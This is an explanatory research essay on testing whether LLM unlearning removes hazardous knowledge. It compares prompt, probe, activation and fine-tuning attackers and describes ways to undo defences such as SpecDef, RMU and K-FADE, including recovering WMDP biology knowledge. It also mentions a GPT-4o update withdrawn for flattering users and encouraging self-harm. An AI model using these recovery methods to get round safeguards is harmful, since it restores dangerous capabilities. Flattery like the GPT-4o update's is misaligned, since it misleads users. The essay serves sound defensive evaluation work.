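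A pretrained BERT-Tiny that had never trained on the news task needed only 75 updates, fewer than the scrubbed model needed before rescaling. Rescaling eliminated most of the scrubbed model's slowness, so that slowness is not evidence of especially thorough removal. The pretrained model is an imperfect reference, though, because it scored only 34% on sport and science news, compared with 96% for the scrubbed models.

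### Using rescaling as a defence

If rescaling can slow training without changing what a model does, developers can use it too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this idea. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers, which measure how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. A compensating layer next to each one cancels the effect on the output. The loss then curves so sharply that normal training updates overshoot.

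In tests on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of 10,000, training with AdamW wrecked the model within a couple of dozen updates in every run, at all five learning rates. Before any attack, the defence hardly affected the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, even with much larger multipliers.

SpecDef removes no information, and an informed attacker can undo it. The simplest way is to multiply each altered layer by its compensating layer, which restores the original. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that a more general attack works even against a defence that hides the compensation. The attacker splits each layer into k layers that together compute the same function, which reduces the largest singular value from M to M^(1/k). With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the new value is 10, and the attacker adds three layers for every original one. The model grows in proportion to k, which takes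 a lot of extra compute, but far less than training a new model. The proof covers defences that slow training by increasing the curvature of the loss through the weights, so a defence that worked some other way could escape it.

### Usable information defined on the weights

V-information doesn't account for these attacks because its predictive family acts on what the released model computes. Letting the family act on the weights instead might fix this. The construction below is a new proposal whose properties follow from the definition, but it has no experimental support yet.

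Let Θ be the released weights, X a question, Y its answer and D the attacker's data. Suppose that chance determines the answers, as with the random birthdays that Deeb and Roger gave to invented people. Otherwise an attack could simply have the right answers written into it. Let P_b be the set of all procedures that cost at most b. Each may edit the weights, train them, search for prompts or read activations, and must end by giving a probability to every possible answer. Then define

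H_b(Y|Θ) = inf over A in P_b of E[−log₂ A(Θ, D, X)(Y)]

H_b(Y|∅) = the same quantity for an attacker without the weights

I_b(Θ→Y) = H_b(Y|∅) − H_b(Y|Θ)

The first quantity is the best loss an attacker can reach with budget b, so it measures protection. The third is how much of the attacker's success came from the weights, so it measures removal.

The one-weight model shows why both are needed. Let Y = SX, where S is a fair random sign, and give the attacker one labelled example. If the model is released with a = 0, the attacker's loss is one bit before any update and zero after one, so the model has no protection against an attacker who can make one update. But the attacker could have found S without the model, by multiplying the example's input by its answer. If that takes no more work than the update, I_b is zero and the removal is complete.

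This definition restores monotonicity in the budget. A procedure that uses at most 100 updates also uses at most 1,000, so raising b never removes a procedure from P_b and never increases H_b(Y|Θ). If attackers with a large budget cannot get below a certain loss, neither can attackers with a smaller budget in the same unit.

Like V-information, I_b is a difference between two terms that can both fall as the attacker's budget grows, so it needs an extra condition to guarantee that it doesn't decrease. It is enough that the attacker's data contain no information about Y and that every budget allows a guess from the base rates, because the loss without the weights then stays fixed. If the data do contain the answers, I_b may rise and then fall, because an attacker with a large enough budget could learn them without the released weights.

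The definition also deals with rescaling. Suppose it costs c to turn the weights Θ into an equivalent set Θ′. An attacker who holds Θ can first pay c and then run any attack on Θ′, so

H_{b+c}(Y|Θ) ≤ H_b(Y|Θ′)

If the reverse change also uses c of the budget, the two loss curves are at most c apart along the budget axis. For the attention tables, c is one pass through some of the weights. A comparison of the filtered and unfiltered models would therefore have to let the attacker choose the best α for each. The two-weight model would be only one edit safer at (0, 0) than at (0, 1).

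### Earlier measures on weights

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) already proposed a way to measure information in the weights. It considers any "readout function" that an attacker might compute from the weights, and compares the function's results on an unlearned model with its results on a model that never saw the forget set. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The paper proves that the divergence between the two distributions of weights is an upper limit on the divergence between the results of any readout. This limit covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then questions it, because that procedure is also a readout.

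A small divergence would therefore guarantee that attackers with any budget do about as well as they would against a model that never saw the data. In the one-weight example, that means they succeed after one update. Like mutual information, the measure also ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, so it would count a securely encrypted copy of the forget set that no realistic attacker could read.

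Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come closer to the proposal above by giving the attacker a budget. They define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on it. C(T|θ) is the length when the program can also use the weights θ, and the information that the weights contain about the task is

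I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ)

Any training examples, prompts or extra weights inside the program count towards its length. Writing the answers into a program therefore makes it longer, and there is no need to assume that the facts are random. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from large models.

But program length does not include computing time. A short program that fine-tunes a model for a year on five examples counts as an easy attack, although few attackers could afford to run it. The two lengths also cannot be computed in general. Any working program gives an upper limit on one of them, but the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

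Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that a tester can estimate by running an attack. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and add up how far its loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss at each update. A large total means slow relearning. The total depends on the learning algorithm. For the one-weight model, it is 0.5 with a learning rate of 1 and about 2.6 with a rate of 0.1. Tran and Woo also prove an upper limit on the total for gradient descent on convex losses, but a developer who wants to guarantee slow relearning needs a lower limit.

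### What is still hard to measure

Estimating H_b is the main difficulty with the repaired definition. Every attack a tester runs gives only an upper bound on the attacker's best loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues can estimate ordinary V-information by fine-tuning two models, one with the input and one with a blank in its place. The version for weights requires searching over optimisers, learning rates, rescalings and prompts at every budget, both with and without the released weights.

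The available data are also too limited for a formal guarantee. With the 157 held-out facts that Deeb and Roger used, and no predicted probability below 1%, the sampling term in Xu and colleagues' error bound is about 2.9 bits at 95% confidence, which is more than the 2 bits in the answer to a four-option question. The bound's complexity term would probably be very large too, for a family that contains every way of fine-tuning a language model.

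Subtracting what the attacker's data supply also requires choosing what to give the attacker in place of the weights. An attacker who starts with nothing, or with a randomly initialised network, has to learn language before learning any biology, so I_b would count the model's general command of English as information about viruses. In the BERT experiment, the random network needed more than 1,000 updates and the pretrained one needed 75, which gives an idea of how much this matters.

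A reference model trained without the forgotten material is a better baseline, if the tester can train one. The difference from this baseline can be negative, because unlearning can damage a model enough to make it a worse starting point than the reference. The tester must run the same search over attacks on both models, including rescaling. In the BERT experiment, the scrubbed model needed 25 updates after rescaling, while the pretrained model needed 75 without it. Because only the scrubbed model was rescaled, it remains unclear whether anything specific to the news task survived the scrub.

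## Do the attacker classes form a single order?

The six attacker classes do not form a single order. One class is at least as strong as another if an attacker in the first can carry out every attack in the second within their own budget. Some pairs have a clear order by this definition, but in others each attacker can carry out an attack that the other cannot.

Let S_A(a, M) be the highest success that class A can reach against a model M with budget a, and define S_B(b, M) in the same way for class B. If A with budget a can simulate B with budget b, then

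S_A(a, M) ≥ S_B(b, M) for every model M

If attacker class A with budget a can simulate class B with budget b, then a removal claim that holds against A at budget a also holds against B at budget b. If neither class can simulate the other, they are incomparable, and a claim that holds against one does not imply that it holds against the other. To prove that they are incomparable, it is enough to find one model on which only A succeeds and another on which only B does.

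V-information gives an order of this kind only for predictors that read the same input and whose entropies are equal when they get no input. It cannot rank an attacker who reads activations against one who types questions, because their inputs differ.

The simulation argument comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as pictures, altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attackers who can only query a classifier have a strict subset of the options open to attackers who have its weights, so attackers with the weights should do at least as well.

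### Pairs with a clear order

Anyone allowed to train nonlinear probes can train a linear one instead, so the nonlinear class is at least as strong when both read the same activations. But a linear probe that reads more of the activations can beat a nonlinear one that reads fewer. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, to stop a linear probe from detecting which texts the model had memorised from the activations of each text's last token. After this training, the best of eight kinds of probe, linear and nonlinear, reached 89.6% accuracy on the last token, while a linear probe that read the average over all the tokens reached 95.5%. For both figures, the attacker could reverse all of a probe's answers if that raised its accuracy.

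A prompt search can include the original question among its candidates, so it is at least as strong as plain prompting. An attacker who can edit activations and choose the prompts can also use plain prompting, by leaving the activations unchanged, or probing, by copying them out.

Weight access includes all of these options and adds training, but only for people with enough computing power to run the model. Someone without it can do less with the weights than a paying customer can do through an API.

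| Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker | How the stronger one simulates the weaker | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Trains a linear probe | Same layer, tokens and labelled examples |
| Plain prompting | Jailbreak (prompt search) | Submits the original question | At least as many queries |
| Nonlinear probe | Access to activations | Copies the activations and trains a probe on them | Same layers and examples, enough compute |
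| Jailbreak (prompt search) | Access to activations | Submits the prompt and changes nothing else | Free choice of prompts, equal means of searching for them |
| Access to activations | Weight access | Runs the model and edits its activations | Enough compute to run the model |

The table has two branches, one for probes and one for prompts, which meet at access to activations. Some real attackers fit on neither branch. For example, a customer who can fine-tune a model through an API but sees only its text output is stronger than one who can only prompt it, but still cannot run a probe.

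Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe a similar order for auditors. With queries alone, an auditor can use test questions, handwritten attacks and some automated searches. Token probabilities make further searches possible, and full access adds gradient-based attacks, edits to activations, and fine-tuning. Access to the developer's documents and training data falls outside this order because it permits none of those attacks but provides information that the weights do not. In unlearning, for example, an attacker with a list of the deleted documents would know what to ask about.

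They also observe that many query-only attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights. For example, an attacker without the weights can estimate a slope from many replies, while one with the weights can compute it directly. It may therefore be possible for each attacker to simulate the other, but practical only for the one with the weights.

### Prompts and probes

A linear probe can read a secret that no prompt can make the network print. This happens, for example, when the network's last activation has two entries, u and s, where s is the secret, and the output table gives s zero weight. This example is the extreme case of the theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues about directions that barely affect the output.

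For the reverse case, suppose the activation at a middle layer holds two fair signs whose product is the secret, and the later layers multiply them and output the result. Asking the model a plain question reveals the secret, but a linear probe on the middle layer recovers 0 bits of it. A nonlinear probe could also multiply the signs, but the later layers of a large network can do calculations that a small probe cannot.

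Rupa and Andy found approximate versions of both cases in trained networks. Pythia-70M can recite the opening of the MIT software licence almost word for word. They trained a linear probe to tell several memorised texts from paraphrases, then tested it on a text it had not seen, so it had to detect some general sign of memorisation. As a control, they measured how well the same kind of probe could separate two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. At layer 4, the probe's accuracy was 64 percentage points above the control. When they removed the direction the probe used, the margin at that layer fell to 16 points, but the model still recited the texts.

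In the other direction, they trained a small four-layer network to memorise the continuations of nine openings, then trained it to imitate a network that had never memorised them. The probability it gave to the memorised continuations fell from 0.978 to 0.000026. A probe still identified the memorised openings with 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% when applied to the imitated network. The trained network's activations evidently still differed for those openings, though this does not show that anyone could recover the continuations from them.

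Prompting and probing become comparable if the person with the probe can run it on any prompt and feed each new word back into the network. The generative probe that Reisizadeh and colleagues used starts as a copy of the output table, so on the last layer, before any training, it reproduces the network's own answers. Someone with this probe and that freedom can therefore do everything that a person typing questions can.

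Reisizadeh and colleagues also describe generative probing as strictly stronger than probing with a classifier. This is true of the two classes of probe, because a table that scores every token also scores the letters A to D, and so can answer multiple-choice questions. But they trained their probes to write out answers, so if one of these probes failed, a probe trained to choose letters might still succeed.

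### Fine-tuning budgets

One fine-tuning budget clearly exceeds another only if it is at least as large in every respect. An attacker with 500 updates, 1,000 documents and ten trials of different settings can simulate one with 100 updates, 500 of the same documents and five trials. But there is no general way to rank 500 updates on 50 documents against 50 updates on 5,000 documents.

The content of the documents matters too. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer network to recall one secret sentence, then edited it to make the secret very improbable. A single update on the secret brought its probability back above 0.9, but fifty updates on background text without the secret left it below 0.003.

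After the edit, a linear probe still distinguished the secret's opening from the controls with 100% accuracy. Rupa and Andy take this and the quick recovery as evidence that the edit had not removed the secret. The evidence is weaker than it sounds. The network had memorised only one secret, and they acknowledge that a probe with one memorised text to recognise reaches 100% by construction. The one update that produced the recovery also trained on the answer, and recovery can be that fast even when a model contains no information about the answer. A network that had never seen the secret would have been a useful comparison. They list a recovery time of two updates for the unedited network, which is puzzling because it already knew the secret.

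### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attackers from several classes on the same 65 models. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions during training with each method, and added a published TAR model.

Five of the 11 attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and the similar AutoPrompt use the gradient of the loss to choose the added text, while BEAST uses the probability of the text. In the fourth, another language model wrote and revised the added text. The fifth was a handwritten prompt that presented the questions as part of an expert answer key.

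The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two added optimised vectors to the activations, either at the input or at layer 5, and another deleted 15% of the weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, one using LoRA on Wikipedia text, one using LoRA on biology papers, and one using full fine-tuning on biology papers. Every attack had to use a single prompt or change for all the questions, which made it less able to supply the individual answers itself.

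The table gives results for the version of each model with the best unlearning score. RR (representation rerouting) is another name for circuit breaking. MT-Bench rates long written answers, so it also reflects fluency.

| Method | WMDP biology, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
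| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score is the fall in WMDP accuracy minus the fall in general ability, all divided by 45 percentage points, the gap between the original accuracy of 70% and the 25% expected from guessing. General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and AGIEval (a quarter). For TAR, WMDP accuracy fell by 42 points and general ability by 38, so the score is 4/45, or 0.09.

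RR would have looked excellent if it had been tested only with prompt attacks, since the best of them raised its score by only two points, to 28%. Tampering raised it to 66%. RR also did better than RMU against prompt attacks and worse against tampering, so a developer's choice between the two could depend on which attacker they expected.

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then compared fine-tuning with a prompt attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had kept the method secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Most of the models are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so these counts amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

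The fine-tuning attacks also needed little training. Che and colleagues write that they all took at most 16 updates and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 updates on 400 examples. Even 50 updates is far fewer than the 10,000 used against the filtered models. One attack, a single update on 64 examples of harmless biology, raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That update could hardly have taught the models so much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

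Searching for a prompt took much more computation than fine-tuning. GCG ran the model at least 5,120 times, while fine-tuning needed between one and 16 forward passes and as many backward passes. The passes processed different amounts of text, so the counts are only a rough guide to the compute used. Still, the attacker with more access could use less compute.

TAR was the only method whose score stayed low after tampering, but its MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.8 to 1.2, and the models often had trouble writing fluently. Resistance to fine-tuning is of little use in a model that can barely answer ordinary questions. Most of these TAR models were trained for about a quarter as many steps as the original, with simulated attacks a quarter as long, so the results may understate what the original method can do. However, TamperBench also found a large loss of ability in a published TAR model.

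### Shared patterns of vulnerability

Che and colleagues also examined how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score. They used principal component analysis, which identifies a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. If every model had one level of resistance and every attack one level of force, we would expect a single pattern to explain nearly all of it. The strongest pattern separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks.

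This result concerns which models are vulnerable to which attacks, not which attackers can simulate others. Two attacks may succeed on the same models even if neither attacker could carry out the other's attack. The success rates of the prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), while those of the tampering attacks were more varied.

Such correlations can help a developer that will release a model only through an API. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not improve predictions for the average prompt attack. Tampering attacks were also poor predictors of performance on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, so the patterns may not carry over to other measures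 of hazardous knowledge.

### When a weaker class appears to win

Fine-tuning did worse than the best prompt attack on one model, and worse than the institute's attack on five. These exceptions do not contradict the simulation argument, which is about whole classes of attacker, because Che and colleagues compared individual attacks. An attacker who has the weights can also use any prompt they know. On the original model, in the first row of the table, the best prompt attack also beat the best tampering attack, by 75% to 71%, so an attacker with the weights could reach at least 75% by using that prompt attack.

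The difference between an attacker class and a single attack also explains why a text-only conversation could beat GCG in the 2026 stress tests of unlearned models. GCG uses the weights, but it is only one of the attacks available to someone with the weights.

The same distinction applies to fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can reach, but it takes a different path, so it may do worse after the same number of updates. Attackers can try both and keep the better result.

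TamperBench found no attack that was strongest on every model. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests written as jailbreaks, was the most harmful on average. Hossain and colleagues gave it an average harmfulness score of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. It scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who ran only this attack could have underestimated the danger of the other seven. The ranking might be different for unlearned knowledge, which TamperBench did not test.

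A defence designed against one attack may leave a model open to others in the same class. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simpler attacks succeeded against models hardened against fine-tuning.

A successful attack by one class of attacker counts against any claim that a stronger class cannot recover the information. If a plain question recovers a fact, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute to run the model can ask the same question. If no attack in a class can succeed, no attack in a weaker class can either, but one failed attack does not show that every attack in the class would fail. For example, a fine-tuned model may fail to answer a question that the released model would have answered. Testers should therefore give each class the highest score from any attack available to it, including attacks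 from weaker classes.

When a weaker class of attacker appears to do better than a stronger one, Athalye and colleagues treat this as a sign that the stronger attack has gone wrong. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to protect image classifiers from attackers who had the weights. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting the gradients that such attacks follow. Using attacks designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

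They suggest further checks on whether an attack is working. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should succeed every time. Testers of unlearning could similarly fine-tune the model on the test answers themselves. If the model still cannot answer the questions, the learning rate or another setting is probably wrong, and the failure of a more realistic attack with the same settings is only weak evidence that the information was removed.

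A probe can score 0% even though another probe in the same attacker class scores 100%. After Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide its memorised texts, a newly trained linear probe on the last layer misclassified every held-out text. Reversing its answers gives another linear probe that is right every time, so an auditor who looked only at the accuracy might wrongly conclude that the information was gone. The test used only a few texts, so this result could partly reflect chance. With seven texts, a probe that has learned nothing averages about 66% if the attacker can reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy therefore compared their results with probes trained on shuffled labels, 95% of which scored no higher than 92.9% even on their best layer.

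## Which attacker should a removal claim be tested against, and how should the claim be stated?

How a developer releases a model, or the vectors it computes, determines most of what an attacker can do. The attacker classes can't be ranked in a single order, so a tester can't simply pick the strongest one. It is easier to start from the release and look for the weakest class that covers everyone who might try to recover the information.

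| Form of release | Weakest adequate attacker | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors that go only to one fixed linear classifier | Linear probe, plus a check of that classifier's decisions | Nobody else sees the vectors |
| Chat service | Prompt search | Queries the provider allows |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer who trains the model, then searches for prompts after the provider's final safeguard | Training and queries the provider allows |
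| Downloadable weights | Fine-tuning, with all the other attacks also allowed | The attacker's money, data and time |

### Fixed classifiers and chat services

A linear test is enough only in the first case. Even then, the developer should check the classifier's final decisions, because applying a cut-off to the scores can reveal an attribute that their averages do not, as the two-sign example showed. If outsiders receive the vectors, as when hospitals share them, the test must use nonlinear probes with access to any labels the recipients have.

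For a chat service, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who receives only the output tokens and their logits (the raw scores before the softmax). *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) assumes much the same, and rules out access to the weights and the training data. Plain questions are too weak a test, since any customer can reword a question or ask it a hundred times. A customer cannot use probes or steering. However, if the provider started from an openly available model, the test should include prompts found with that model's weights.

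A provider can also repair a service after a failure. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A jailbreak that testers miss therefore does less lasting damage in a chat service than in a published model.

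### Fine-tuning services

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API can change its weights a great deal, but the provider can unlearn the hazardous material again before serving the customer's version. A developer who has published the weights cannot do this for copies that other people fine-tune.

RMU's developers had the first situation in mind. In July 2024 an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, described an attack that uses activations from both the original model and the RMU version. The attack averages the difference between the two sets of activations on hazardous prompts, then removes that direction from the RMU model's activations. This recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on WMDP's biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity.

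One of RMU's developers replied in the comments that their paper had focused mostly on fine-tuning through an API, where the provider can apply unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the model. The developer welcomed the tests against other attackers and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning. The attack is strong evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in the weights, but much weaker evidence against RMU as a safeguard for an API, because a customer who sees only text could not carry it out.

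The provider's last move is useful only if it is cheap enough to repeat for every customer. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, tested a way to do this with a method called K-FADE. It takes a few large steps of the form

θ ← θ + ηG⁻¹∇L_F(θ)

where L_F rises as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set, and η sets the size of the step. The matrix G estimates how strongly each change in the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse favours changes that leave those outputs alone.

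On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, and MMLU fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. An attack of 200 updates, of eight sequences each, then restored nearly all of the biology score. For models unlearned with RMU or ELM, training on Wikipedia text fully restored it. K-FADE withstood training on Wikipedia text better than they did, but failed against training on related biology papers.

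McKinney and colleagues then reapplied the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

The provider computes the difference in brackets once and adds it to each customer's model, with no further training. This lowered the biology score again, even when the customer had trained on part of the forget set. It worked considerably better with K-FADE's update than with RMU's or ELM's, but it restored only some of the unlearning, and McKinney and colleagues say K-FADE is not an effective defence for open weights.

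The customers in this experiment did not plan for the provider's final step. The earlier one-weight model, which computes aX when the right answer is X, shows what planning might achieve. Suppose the original model has a = 1 and the unlearned one has a = 0, so the stored update is −1. If a customer trains the model back to a = 1, the provider reapplies the update and returns it to a = 0. But a customer who trains on answers twice as large as the true ones reaches a = 2, and the update then leaves a = 1, the full capability. Such data may be much harder to construct for a language model, but a test of a fine-tuning service should include customers who try to construct it.

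The provider also limits the attacker's budget, because it decides how many examples and updates it will sell, although one attacker may open several accounts. It can inspect the training data too, but Casper and colleagues note that detecting harmful data that a customer has disguised is still an open problem.

### Downloadable weights

Nobody can cap the budget of someone who has downloaded the weights, so the developer has to estimate what a likely attacker would spend. Qi, Wei and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), write that durable safeguards promise to raise the attacker's costs. A developer should therefore state the budget in money and hours as well as in updates. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. They are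 unsure how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would slow an attacker.

The test should also cover what ordinary users do to a model. Many quantise it, rounding the weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can cancel changes that small, so a user could undo the unlearning by accident.

Developers rarely run any of these tests before a release. Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

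### Testing beyond the expected attacker

One reason to test a chat service against attackers who have the weights is that prompt attacks keep improving. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* warns that a model may pass probing and jailbreak tests and still reveal information about bioweapons to someone who finds a new jailbreak. If the information is no longer in the weights, a better prompt can't bring it out. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise treats every harmful association left in a model's weights as a potential target for extraction.

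Weights can also leak, or the developer may publish them later. A chat service is often the first stage of a gradual release, and a defence that suits that stage may be useless once the weights are public.

The provider may have kept the original model, which weakens the argument from leaks. Li and colleagues suggest that providers serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers. A thief who reached the provider's servers could then take the original. Deleting the original does not help if the provider stores K-FADE's update for reuse, because subtracting the update from the unlearned weights recovers the original exactly. Testing the unlearned weights against a thief makes sense only if the thief could not get either the original or the update.

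Requiring every defence to withstand fine-tuning would also rule out RMU, which did little harm to Zephyr's general knowledge. TAR held up much better against fine-tuning but harmed its model a good deal more. A company that keeps its weights secure would be accepting that harm for protection against attacks its customers can't mount, so without RMU it might reasonably choose no unlearning at all.

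The best compromise is probably for the developer to run the stronger tests and publish the results, but to judge whether the defence is good enough for that release against the expected attacker. The stronger tests then show how much margin the defence has. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the defence should have to pass the stronger tests too.

### What a complete claim states

Two removal claims are comparable only if both specify the following:

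- **Target information:** the attribute, facts or capability, and the labels or questions that stand for it in the test.
- **Access:** what the attacker can see and change, what they already know, and whether the provider acts after them.
- **Family or budget:** for a probe, the predictive family and the number of labelled examples; for prompts, the number of queries and restarts; for fine-tuning, the data, updates, learning rates, trainable weights and trials of settings.
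- **Reference model:** the result of the same attack on a model that never learned the information, or a statement that no such model exists.
- **Threshold:** the highest score, or number of bits, that counts as removal, which the developer should choose before running the test.
- **Utility kept:** the lowest acceptable performance on other tasks, including harmless ones close to the target.

The threshold depends on the purpose of the claim. It should limit the attacked model's score if the purpose is to prevent misuse, and the attacked model's difference from the reference model if the purpose is to show that somebody's data is gone.

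Some researchers already report much of this. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a framework for testing unlearning in models that handle images as well as text. Under this framework, researchers who test prompt attacks should report the access level, the query budget, the number of restarts and a separate success rate for each variant. Writing the first words of the model's answer counts as a different kind of access. For fine-tuning, the budget consists of the number of examples and updates, the learning rate, the weights the attacker trains and, for LoRA, the rank, which sets the size of the added tables.

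The framework measures recovery as

R_A = A_f(M_a) − A_f(M_u)

where A_f is the score on held-out questions about the forgotten material, M_u is the unlearned model and M_a is the same model under attack. Testers report this at several budgets, next to the change on matched questions about other material. They also train a reference model with the same budget.

Their summary table leaves out some of these details and gives each method one robustness score, the average of three scores for attacks on the model, its inputs and its outputs. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, ranked first with 0.881. But the model's utility score fell from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066 after it, so the model probably resisted attacks largely because it could no longer answer most questions. Chen and colleagues also make this point.

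The original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.759 for robustness, higher than four of the ten unlearning methods. R_A measures a gain, and a model that has forgotten nothing has little to regain, as in Ataee and Triantafillou's comparison.

### A vague claim rewritten

If a company used K-FADE on Zephyr-7B and announced that its chatbot "has unlearned hazardous biology", that claim would be much broader than the published results support. The limits in this table are only examples, since a real developer would have to set them before seeing any results.

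| Item | Claim | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Target information | Knowledge that answers WMDP's biology questions | – |
| Access | Outputs and token scores; no access to weights or activations | – |
| Budget | Each question once, in its standard wording | – |
| Reference model | None available | Original model 64.3%, guessing 25% |
| Threshold | At most 35% correct | 30.1%, with a standard error of 1.3 points |
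| Utility kept | MMLU at least 57%, MT-Bench at least 6.8 out of 10 | 57.2% and 6.91 |

The company could say, "Someone who asks our model each WMDP biology question once, in its standard wording, will get correct answers to at most 35% of them, compared with 64.3% before unlearning. The model still scores at least 57% on MMLU and at least 6.8 on MT-Bench."

The budget in the rewritten claim is too small for a chat service, whose customers can search for better prompts. The company would have to run such a search and report the number of queries. For a fine-tuning service, the budget might be 200 updates on the customer's data, followed by the company's reapplied update and then a prompt search. If the company published the weights, the same 200 updates with no reapplied update would be enough to refute the claim.

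The utility limits are also too loose. When McKinney and colleagues asked the K-FADE model to describe how a virus enters a host cell, which is school biology, it produced gibberish. A loss like this barely lowers the MMLU average. The company should add a minimum score on harmless questions about viruses and cells, and this model might well fail it.
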